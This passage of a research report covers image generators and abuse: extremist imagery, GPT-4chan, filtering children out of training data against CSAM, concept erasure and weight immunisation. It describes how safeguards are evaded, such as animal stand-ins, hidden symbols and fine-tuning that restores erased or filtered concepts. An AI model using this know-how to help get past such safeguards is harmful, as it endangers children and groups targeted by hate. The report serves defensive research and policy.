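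These percentages measure how often a model complies with detailed descriptions of hateful scenes, so they don't show how common such pictures are. Animal characters may also get past safeguards that would stop the same scene with people. OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 found that well under 1% of attempts to provoke hateful content succeeded, but that was a different version, inside a product with additional checks, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Still, given the results of Chu and colleagues, a propagandist has little reason to train a model for this type of picture.

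Hosted video generators have similar weaknesses. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four of them with 50 antisemitic and hateful prompts. The tools produced antisemitic or hateful videos at least 40% of the time, according to ADL's *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025).

### The tools extremists were seen using

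The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremist media, reviewed how neo-Nazis and white supremacists used AI from January 2023 to May 2024. Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) write in *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence* that extremists "develop their own engines" or find loopholes in mainstream ones. The public version of their review gives no example of an engine that extremists developed. Companies host all the generators it names, which are DALL-E and Midjourney for pictures, Sora for video and Suno for songs.

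*Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination* (Borgonovo, 2024), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research network, also describes no image model that extremists had altered. Borgonovo found two far-right Telegram channels devoted to AI images that had together posted nearly 8,000 of them. The images glorified German soldiers, attacked Jews and black people, or put memes such as Pepe in Nazi dress. Borgonovo reports that users of such channels had modified language models to remove their restrictions, but concludes that they relied on existing models for visual propaganda.

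More recent reports also concern easy, general-purpose tools. *Exploiting the Algorithm* (Sibley and Bowes) describes Grok as popular with the British extreme right. GNET (2026) found supporters of the extreme right, jihadists and online fans of mass killers using the same free app, which animates still pictures, to glorify attackers. Novara Media's *The Far Right Likes to Hallucinate Threats. So Does AI* reports that a neo-Nazi creator made an animated series full of racist stereotypes entirely with Sora, at a far lower cost than ordinary animation.

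Pictures with a hidden symbol are an intermediate case. Some software lets a user set a shape for the picture to follow, so that a landscape looks like a face or an emblem from a distance. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* documents extremists using this to hide Nazi symbols and calls for violence, and 4chan threads from about September 2023 that taught others how to make such images. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which showed a mountain range with Hitler's face in it. The billboard company said the messages had been discreet enough to pass its filters. In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), researchers reproduced the technique with 23 hateful phrases and 39 images of hate symbols. They used an open model and a general-purpose add-on for controlling composition, neither of which had been trained on hateful material. Removing hate-trained models from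 a platform would therefore not prevent the technique, though a hosted service can refuse to offer such an add-on.

The best sign that some extremists fine-tune image models comes from a small study of 4chan. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, saw users of the political board share guides on fine-tuning models for a particular look, though users discussed and used DALL-E more often. The researchers started with about 900 images from the board and from an X account known for reposting its material, and ended with 66 distinct pictures that software had classified as AI-made. Nineteen of these were racist, nineteen were antisemitic, and six contained Nazi imagery, with some overlap. The researchers did not count the pictures by tool. The sample could not have supported such a count, because it was small and whoever ran the X account had chosen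 much of it.

Researchers who monitor extremist imagery see the posted picture and sometimes a conversation about it, but they can rarely tell from the picture which model made it. Someone who trained an adapter at home and kept quiet about it would not appear in any of these reports. Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, observes that little is known about the scale or popularity of white supremacists' particular tactics. The monitors have good evidence that hosted tools are in use, but they cannot estimate an upper limit on the use of custom models.

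### When the symbols disappear and the message stays

A hosted generator that refuses to draw a swastika can still help a far-right campaign. In *Re-generating hate* (2026), Fraser Crichton and Guillen Torres tested this with images that had circulated on Telegram and X around the 2023 Dublin riots and the 2024 unrest in Southport. They turned the images into text prompts, then used commercial models to generate new pictures. The models often removed the most explicit markers of hate but kept the underlying bias or expressed it in another form.

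Crichton and Torres attribute this to biases and aesthetic tendencies built into commercial models, which they think suit far-right visual culture. The experiment can't easily separate that cause from others. Converting a picture into a written description loses detail, so some markers may have disappeared before the generator received anything. The bias may also have been in the prompt the model was following. Whatever the cause, moderators face the same practical problem, because the new picture contains less that a filter would recognise.

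Many campaigns do not need banned symbols. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, collected 883 posts with AI content that the German far right published from April 2023 onwards. According to ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), users illustrated events they might have no real pictures of, such as crimes by migrants, and posts calling for mass deportation got some of the most engagement. After attacks in Southampton and Belfast, ISD found AI-made posters for protests that later became riots in Belfast, and a viral picture of a police officer with demonic claws. A generator can draw most of these images without breaking a rule against Nazi imagery.

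Social media companies have trouble with the same sort of material. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* reports that the AI-made antisemitic posts that stayed online were typically implicit and relied on coded language, mockery or humour. Chu and colleagues tested five automatic detectors on 4,370 of their hateful animal pictures. The best, GPT-5.5, recognised 73.9%, and all five missed the same 10.4%. A detector fine-tuned on such pictures scored 0.979 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.864 for the best existing detector. The test pictures came from the same experiment, so the score may be lower for animals or scenes that were not in its training data.

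### GPT-4chan: a custom model for text

The best-documented model fine-tuned on extremist material produces text. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, presented GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on a published collection of posts that others had scraped from 4chan's political board between 2016 and 2019. The collection covered 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board without telling its users. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

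Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face with a warning that the model was very likely to produce racist, antisemitic and other hateful text. Researchers objected at once, some in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied there that the company disapproved of the bots but had decided after much internal debate to keep the model. He said it could help researchers study what such data does to a model, and that the page carried clear warnings. The company had also switched off the widget for trying the model in a browser. Critics replied that the greater risk came from people who downloaded the weights and automated the posting.

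Hugging Face then hurriedly released a feature for restricting access to a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. The company acted within days, far faster than it later did with many models of real people, but this was a single notorious model whose maker had announced what it was.

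Kilcher argued that nobody had shown any concrete harm and that people could do the same with existing models. The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan saved people the work of training such a model, and that Kilcher could have asked researchers to apply for access by email. That reply was persuasive for text models in 2022 but is less so for image models in 2026, because the unmodified ones that Chu and colleagues tested generated most of the hateful scenes described in the prompts.

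Some extremists do seem to want their own language models. Swindle's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* reports that MEMRI found customised chatbots that imitate Hitler, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an early-stage project to build a language model that promotes Nazi ideology. Training material may be one reason for the difference between language and image models. A language model can learn directly from the millions of posts on a political forum, but an image model needs captions, and 4chan's users do not label their pictures as Danbooru's do. The lack of labels would hinder a broad model of far-right imagery more than an adapter for a single symbol, which needs only a few examples.

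### Why the evidence is thinner than for sexual content

Differences in demand are probably the main reason extremist imagery depends less on custom models than sexual imagery does. Someone who wants sexual pictures of a particular woman usually cannot use pictures of someone else, so each target creates demand for a new model or a new edit. One successful propaganda picture, however, can serve a whole movement. Chu and colleagues mention an AI-made TikTok image of a gorilla in a pink wig, mocking black women, that reached 3.9 million views before its removal. A group that needs a few effective pictures can spend an afternoon rewording prompts for a hosted service, then add a slogan or a symbol in ordinary editing software.

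Training custom models also takes skill, although this may not remain an obstacle. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, argues that cybercriminals currently drive the most sophisticated harmful uses of AI and that their knowledge is increasingly spreading to violent extremists. Hobbyists have already made LoRA training fairly easy. If hosted services became much better at refusing hateful requests, more extremists would have a reason to learn it.

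Extremist imagery as a whole also lacks the kind of legal definition that lets analysts count CSAM. *Hateful extremism and the law academic review* notes that no British statute criminalises hateful extremism as such, although stirring up racial hatred is an offence. The Commission for Countering Extremism, a British government body, found that people could lawfully praise terrorists to a wide audience as long as they avoided encouraging terrorism. If a model generates images that praise terrorists, many of them may therefore be lawful.

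As a test, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, Jonathan Hall, created a chatbot that imitated Osama bin Laden. It was soon deleted, but it was not illegal, DIGIT reports. Helping someone to encourage terrorism, for example by building a language model for that purpose, would be an offence. Hall has suggested a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to the John O'Groat Journal. Such a ban would depend on what a program was designed to do, which is hard to establish from an adapter that generates old uniforms or a cartoon frog.

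The ADL has asked companies to audit the open models they host to make sure nobody has explicitly trained them to spread hate. Such an audit could provide the missing count of these models. The platform would first have to decide which symbols and caricatures to look for, then check what each adapter produces as well as its label.

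## Removing children from the training data: a test of filtering

Data filtering removes a category of images from the training set before a developer trains the base model. It appears useful for open-weight models because users cannot switch it off, as they can an output filter. Removing known abuse images, as LAION did when it cleaned its list of links, is a first step toward preventing CSAM, but a model can still combine things it has seen only in separate pictures. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader filter that tries to remove every picture of a child. They concluded that it offers limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

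### Combining what a model has seen separately

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa and Lubana, 2023) studied how diffusion models combine concepts, using artificial data to control which attributes appeared together in training. A model's success at a combination depended on the product of its success rates on the parts. For example, two abilities that each work half the time give 25%, while two that each work 90% of the time give 81%. A combination can therefore seem to appear suddenly during training. The same arithmetic is the rationale for filtering, because if the model cannot draw one of the two parts at all, the product is zero.

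Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showed the effect with photographs of faces. They trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture that showed both. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses if the training set contained enough examples of each.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, recommends that developers of open models make their best efforts not to include both children and adult sexual content in the training data. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and others committed to the wider set of principles in April 2024, according to Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (2024).

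A developer can follow this advice by removing sexual images, images of children, or all images of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite an early model whose developers removed all images of people and then could not get it to draw any, but few users would want such a generator.

### Stable Diffusion 2 removed the sexual images

Stability AI had already chosen to remove adult content rather than images of children when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It used LAION's own NSFW detector to filter a subset of LAION-5B (Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*). Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users on Discord that an open model could not have both children and NSFW content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*).

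Many users called the filtering censorship. "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" one asked on Discord, as Artnet News reported. Mostaque replied that nobody had given him a good reason to publish a model containing both children and sexual content, and that people could add sexual content back by fine-tuning. He was right about fine-tuning, but in saying so he conceded that the filter would not stop anyone willing to train a derivative model.

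The filter also removed far more than pornography. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate images of people. The company published version 2.1 about two weeks after the first release, with a less aggressive filter that removed fewer pictures by mistake.

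*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that version 2.0 could still generate nudity after its training data was filtered. According to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), version 2.1 produced fewer explicit pictures when users asked for them directly, but still drew nude women in response to some less direct requests because it associated certain descriptions of art with nude women.

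Evidence of how people used the model is more encouraging for filtering. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Civitai for three common words for sexual content and found only 128 pictures made with the 2.x models, compared with at least 179,345 for the 1.x models and at least 300,000 for SDXL, released in July 2023. There were 186 NSFW derivatives of the 2.x models, 37,075 of the 1.x models and 19,015 of SDXL.

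These totals exaggerate the filter's effect, because people made few derivatives of any kind from Stable Diffusion 2. On Civitai, the 1.x models had 0.49 NSFW derivatives for each ordinary one, and the 2.x models had 0.20. Combined with the totals, these ratios imply roughly 76,000 ordinary derivatives of the 1.x models and about 900 of the 2.x models. The ratio fell by more than half, but most of the difference in totals comes from version 2's general unpopularity. The filter probably contributed to that unpopularity by removing so many images of people from the training data, as did a new text encoder, which Fortune (2022) reports made it harder to imitate particular artists. Users who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1.

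Of the three families, SDXL had the highest ratio of NSFW to ordinary derivatives, at 0.69. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers from SDXL's heavy NSFW use that Stability AI had resumed training on NSFW images, although the company's technical report gave no details. Yet *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that the unmodified SDXL generated less explicit content than its predecessors, so testing only the base model's output at release would have missed what people later made from it.

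### How hard is hard enough?

Creţu and colleagues chose the other option and removed images of children from the training data. They argue that "person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", so it should be easier to filter. To measure precisely how much this helps, they borrowed the idea of a security game from cryptography.

The game has two players, a developer who has built a model and an adversary who wants a forbidden picture. The adversary may first modify the model if the way it was released allows this, and then makes one request using a chosen strategy. The model generates a picture, and the adversary wins if a judge decides that it shows what the adversary wanted.

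A perfectly secure model would never lose to any strategy. Nobody can prove that about an image generator, and nobody can test every possible request, so the researchers ask how many attempts a given adversary needs. Let $r$ be the chance of winning with one attempt. The chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-r)^n$ if the attempts are independent. The measure of difficulty, $Q_\alpha$, is the smallest $n$ for which

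$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of success that the adversary wants. Creţu and colleagues set it at 95%. If one attempt in twenty succeeds ($r = 0.05$), the adversary needs 59 tries, because 58 give a probability just under 95%. If one in four succeeds ($r = 0.25$), 11 tries are enough. When $r$ is small, the answer is close to $3/r$, so a filter that forced an adversary to make a million attempts would have to reduce the success rate to about three in a million.

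Time matters as well as the number of attempts. If modifying the model takes time $t_1$, and generating and judging each picture takes $t_2$, the defence works when

$$t_1 + t_2 Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, which might be 20 years. For a hosted model that users cannot modify, $t_1$ is zero and the defence has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. For an open model, the defence should make modification take about as much work as training a new model. Existing fine-tuning methods take less than an hour, so the researchers concentrated on $Q_\alpha$.

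### Finding the children

A developer has to find pictures of children before removing them. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for doing this on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some searched the captions, and others asked an AI model about the picture. The best combination of methods for one set found 93.9% of its pictures with children, and the best for the other found 92.4%.

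Even at these detection rates, many pictures of children would remain in a large training set. About 7% of the pictures in one of the collections used in the test contain a child. If the same share held in a training set of two billion pictures, about 140 million would contain a child, and a detector that missed 6% of those would leave more than eight million.

It is not clear how few would be safe. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a text-to-image model can imitate a particular face or art style once it appears in 200 to 600 training images. These numbers do not carry over directly to a whole category such as children, but as a rough guide, leaving only 600 of those 140 million pictures would require a detector that found 99.9996% of them. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing even 99.9% of a dangerous category would keep a model from learning it.

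The most sensitive detector also raised many false alarms. In the first labelled set, it flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and nearly two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no child in them. For the larger of the two collections the team later filtered, the most sensitive method would have cost $23,400 and taken 11,920 days if it processed one picture at a time, so the team used a cheaper method that found 87.3% of the children there.

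### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two public collections, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. Both models in each pair used the Stable Diffusion 1.x design, the same initial weights and the same order of training pictures, so that filtering would be the main difference between them.

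The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test the models on CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The child stands for the category that the filter removes, and the glasses stand for the sexual content that remains in the data. The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to rate how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and at least three people rated each picture.

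Filtering made the combination harder to produce. On the seven-point scale, confidence was about two points lower for the filtered models' pictures. But an adversary needed only 12 attempts with the CC3M model, and 9 with the LAION-Face model, for a 95% chance of at least one success. By the formula above, 12 attempts imply that 22% to 24% of individual attempts succeeded. With automated help in choosing requests, the number of attempts needed fell to 9 and 7, respectively.

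Raters also judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be much older, about 15 on average, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. For the 12 attempts, a picture counted as a success if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child in glasses, so many successes must have been pictures of teenagers, some of them close to adulthood. The filter would have appeared more effective under a stricter test, although a picture of a sixteen-year-old can also be CSAM.

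Most of this protection disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. None of the pictures had to show a child wearing glasses, because the models had already learned about glasses from pictures of adults. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

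Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers personalised models to depict one of three child actors. They used 120 pictures and five raters from their own team, because they did not want to show strangers generated pictures of identifiable children, so the test could have missed a modest effect. But there is good reason to expect little effect, because the person who personalises a model supplies pictures of the child even if the developer removed children from the training data.

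### A perfect filter

A better detector would leave fewer children in the data, so Creţu and colleagues also asked what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon character that was certainly absent from its training data because the character was released in November 2022, after the model was finished. No request produced the character, even with detailed descriptions of it.

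The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito. Afterwards, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85.

The experiment tested only one cartoon character, and one member of the team judged the pictures. Children could be harder to restore because they vary far more than a cartoon, but a model trained without them would still have learned a great deal about adults, who resemble them closely. The experiment does show that removing a concept completely from the training data does not always prevent a user from adding it later with a small set of pictures.

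*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that extra effort deters casual users. That still holds after this result, since anyone who wants the missing content must do some training. The argument is weaker for people who make CSAM, whom Creţu and colleagues describe as highly motivated and likely to cooperate. One of them can do the training and the others can download the result, as already happens on dark web forums. They can also avoid the filtered model, as users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 did. A developer who wants to protect open weights against retraining therefore needs something besides clean data, such as changes to the weights.

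### Women, mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the many other things those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for images of a woman, a mother and a playground, and had people rate the results.

Filtering made the LAION-Face model much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that collection includes a face, and the faces at a playground mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. The filtered CC3M model was not significantly worse, presumably because more than half of the pictures in CC3M have no people in them and enough empty playgrounds remained.

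Raters judged mothers to be about 12 years older in pictures from the filtered CC3M model and about 9 years older in those from the filtered LAION-Face model. Mothers photographed with small children are usually young, and the filter had removed those pictures. The age of women overall did not change significantly. The filtered LAION-Face model also rendered both women and mothers more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings too, but did not measure this.

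A more cautious filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and created others. The LAION-Face model no longer depicted mothers as significantly older, but the CC3M model became worse at depicting playgrounds. Standard automatic measures of image quality barely reflected these changes because they average over many subjects. A developer relying on them could unknowingly release a model that depicts mothers inaccurately.

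Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to reduce the problem with playgrounds, because more examples would remain after filtering. They do not expect size alone to correct the mothers' ages. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the remaining pictures will be unrepresentative however many there are.

### How far a pair of glasses can stand in for CSAM

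Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complex. Their pictures show faces and clothed people, and the experiment did not test bodies or poses. Glasses look much the same on everyone, so they may be unusually easy to transfer from adults to children. If so, combining children with nudity could take a model more than 12 attempts.

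The filter missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, and some of those children were probably wearing glasses. The filtered models may therefore have trained on a few direct examples of children in glasses, whereas a developer trying to prevent CSAM would also search for known abuse images and remove them. The experiment by Kale and colleagues avoids this problem, since none of their training pictures showed a blond person in glasses. But hair colour and glasses are both small changes to an adult face, so their experiment is no closer to the real case in other respects.

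The test probably overstates how well filtering works, because the models were small. Commercial generators learn from far more pictures, which leaves more undetected children in the data and makes the models better at combining concepts. The results for the two collections fit this, since the model trained on the larger one needed fewer attempts.

The exact number of attempts is therefore weak evidence about CSAM. The finding about fine-tuning depends less on the choice of glasses, because it follows mainly from the user's ability to supply whatever the developer removed.

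Testing directly whether a filtered model can produce CSAM would be more conclusive, but almost nobody is allowed to do it. Kale and colleagues explain that generating CSAM is illegal in the United States even for research. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold the material but not to test whether a model can produce it. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to run such tests but often lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let a few vetted institutions do this securely. Until then, developers have to rely on substitute tests, and a filter that passes a test with glasses could still fail against CSAM.

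### Why filtering may still help a hosted model

On a hosted service, the user normally cannot fine-tune the model and the company sees every attempt, so a filter may be useful even if it makes abuse only modestly harder. Suppose the company's other checks notice one abusive request in ten. Someone who succeeds within 3 attempts has a 27% chance of triggering an alert, while someone who needs 12 has a 72% chance. This calculation optimistically assumes that the checks work independently each time, but it shows how a filter that cannot prevent abuse on its own could make other safeguards more effective.

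Some evidence supports combining data filtering with safeguards applied during generation. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested a method that steers a model away from inappropriate content during image generation. Applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced such content more than version 2's data filtering did alone, and applying it to the filtered version 2 worked best. The test covered several kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, so it supports the general principle of combining safeguards more than any particular estimate for CSAM.

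Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own and call for research on combining it with other safeguards. They warn that offenders could spread their attempts over several accounts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models. This would reopen the easiest way around the filter unless the company checked the training pictures, which it could do because customers would have to upload them.

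## Erasing concepts and making weights resist retraining

Filtering the training data did little to protect open models because users could put the missing concept back with a small set of pictures. Developers can also edit a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which is called concept erasure. A second defence, often called immunisation, tries to alter the weights so that harmful fine-tuning works badly. Erasure takes little compute and is fairly effective as long as nobody trains the model further. Immunisation has worked well mainly against the kind of retraining its designers anticipated.

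### Training a model to steer away from a concept

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the best-known erasure methods, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs only the concept's name and no pictures, because the model already contains the knowledge of what to remove. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in a partly finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes. ESD then trains a second copy towards this target:

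$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the original weights, $\theta$ the edited weights, $c$ the concept, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Image generators normally add a multiple of the bracketed difference to make a picture fit its prompt more closely. ESD subtracts it, so a prompt naming the concept steers the edited model away from the concept.

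The effect of ESD depends on which layers it edits. If it edits only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, the effect is mostly limited to prompts that contain the concept's name. This works well for erasing an artist's style. Models often generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so ESD edits the other layers to erase nudity.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the edited model on 4,703 prompts known to provoke inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 134 of its images, compared with 796 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI had used 150,000 hours of processor time to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, while the ESD edit needed only 1,000 small training updates.

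Erasing one concept also degraded others somewhat. When the team erased ten kinds of object, one per model, a classifier's recognition rate fell on average from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Churches were hard to erase because the model tended to remove the crosses but keep the buildings. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the damage to pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

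The paper claimed that even users with access to the weights could not circumvent the erasure. This is true in the sense that there is no separate filter to delete, but those users can also retrain the model, and the target above only trains it to steer away from a concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that avoid a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. If the ability remains, later training may expose it again.

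### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can accidentally bring back erased concepts, an effect they called concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each edited model on randomly chosen material of the same general kind that excluded the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They then prompted each model for the erased concepts and used automatic classifiers to judge the pictures.

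The table gives the share of pictures from version 1.4 in which the classifiers found the erased content, before and after fine-tuning. The erased content included objects (cars, ships and birds) and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment).

| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
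| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

UCE was by far the most stable. It directly calculates a change to the cross-attention weights, without training the model, so that a celebrity's name leads to something general, such as "a person". This works for concepts that depend on a particular word, but it did much less for unsafe content, leaving 64.9% of pictures unsafe before any fine-tuning. The prompts in that test had each been rated at least 70% likely to give an inappropriate picture, so UCE had erased little that fine-tuning could bring back. Sexual content resembles this harder case because many different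 wordings can produce it.

Some models also produced an erased concept when asked for something else, such as an erased car when asked for an aeroplane. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, did this in at least one test. Users could therefore see content they never requested, from a model whose developer had advertised it as safe.

Although the celebrity pictures were "harmless", they were fairly similar to pictures of other celebrities. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested material much less similar to the erased concept. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then used DreamBooth to teach the model about one particular dog from four photographs. For the model edited with ESD, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24%. The concept returned only partly, but a user training a model on dog photographs would have little reason to expect any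 return.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model with a single matrix of weights, $W$. Suppose that the erased concept occupies certain directions, $C$, and that training on the new pictures pushes the weights in another set of directions. Let $\gamma$ measure how far the two sets overlap. If the erasure was perfect to begin with, the push that fine-tuning exerts within the erased directions satisfies

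$$\|P_C(\nabla_W L_t)\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $L_t$ is the training loss, $P_C$ picks out the part of the push that lies in $C$, and $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the amount of noise in the picture. With any overlap at all, the right-hand side is above zero and some of the concept comes back. A second result shows that a slight push can cause a large change if the training pictures vary little in the erased directions. Real generators are not linear, so this proves nothing about Stable Diffusion itself. It does explain why a developer can't rely on users choosing unrelated subjects, since a person and a dog share light, texture, anatomy and much else.

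Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model face the same risk. *Safety Alignment Backfires* points out that a customer's benign fine-tuning may weaken the model's suppression of harmful content even if the company keeps the weights private. The company can at least test the customized model before making it available. With open weights, the user would have to run that test, and many don't know they should.

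Researchers have also deliberately recovered erased concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current methods mainly break the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept.

### Rehearsing the user's training before release

A developer can try to make a model's weights hard to retrain for harmful tasks. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the general idea under the name task blocking. The model is meant to remain useful for its intended tasks but be such a poor starting point for a harmful one that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. The developer can aim to increase the amount of data or computing the adversary needs.

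In a small experiment, they tried to stop a language model from learning to identify a person's gender from text while still letting it learn to identify the person's profession. Training the model to be bad at the first task didn't by itself make that task much harder to relearn. The defence worked only when the developer simulated the adversary's training as part of their own.

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied this approach to image generators. Their method repeats two steps, one nested inside the other:

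1. Simulate a user who fine-tunes the current weights on pictures of the forbidden concept.
2. Change the weights that the developer will release so that the simulated fine-tuning gives a worse result.

In symbols, the developer looks for

$$\max_{\theta} L(x_1, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L(x_2, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

The released weights are $\theta$, and $\phi$ is whatever the user trains, such as an adapter. $L$ is the usual error in predicting noise, $c$ is the forbidden concept, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate batches of pictures of it. The user minimises the error, and the developer chooses $\theta$ so that the error stays large even after the user's best effort. Simulating the user's full training in every round would take too long, so IMMA approximates it with a single training step and carries the result over to the next round. When Zheng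 and Yeh left out this step and only maximised the error, they also ruined the model for other subjects.

IMMA was tested on models from which ESD had already erased one of ten objects. Before retraining, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures. After a short LoRA training on the object, the rate rose to 45.5% without IMMA but only to 2.2% with it. IMMA also made the models worse at generating the other nine objects. Even before any fine-tuning, recognition of those objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and in the model immunised against garbage trucks it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Few developers would release a general image generator that had lost this much ability to block a single concept.

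IMMA was less effective for nudity. After retraining, the unprotected model still produced about 60% less detectable nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the immunised model about 80% less, so IMMA roughly halved the amount.

Immunisation also did less against DreamBooth, the personalisation method that people use for faces. Zheng and Yeh immunised models against ten specific items, such as one purse or one chair, and measured how much less the resulting pictures resembled the item. On one standard measure the average reduction was 12%, and for the chair and a lighthouse the immunised model reproduced the item more closely than the unprotected one did. A more basic obstacle is that the developer needs photographs of each item in advance. A company could perhaps immunise a model against a few hundred celebrities, but not against every private person whose acquaintance might someday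 want to train a deepfake model of them.

### Why blocking one subject damages others

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how immunisation can work. The condition number, $\kappa$, describes how unevenly the training error curves in different directions. In the simplest case, each step of ordinary gradient descent, even with the best step size, reduces the remaining distance to the solution only by a factor of

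$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

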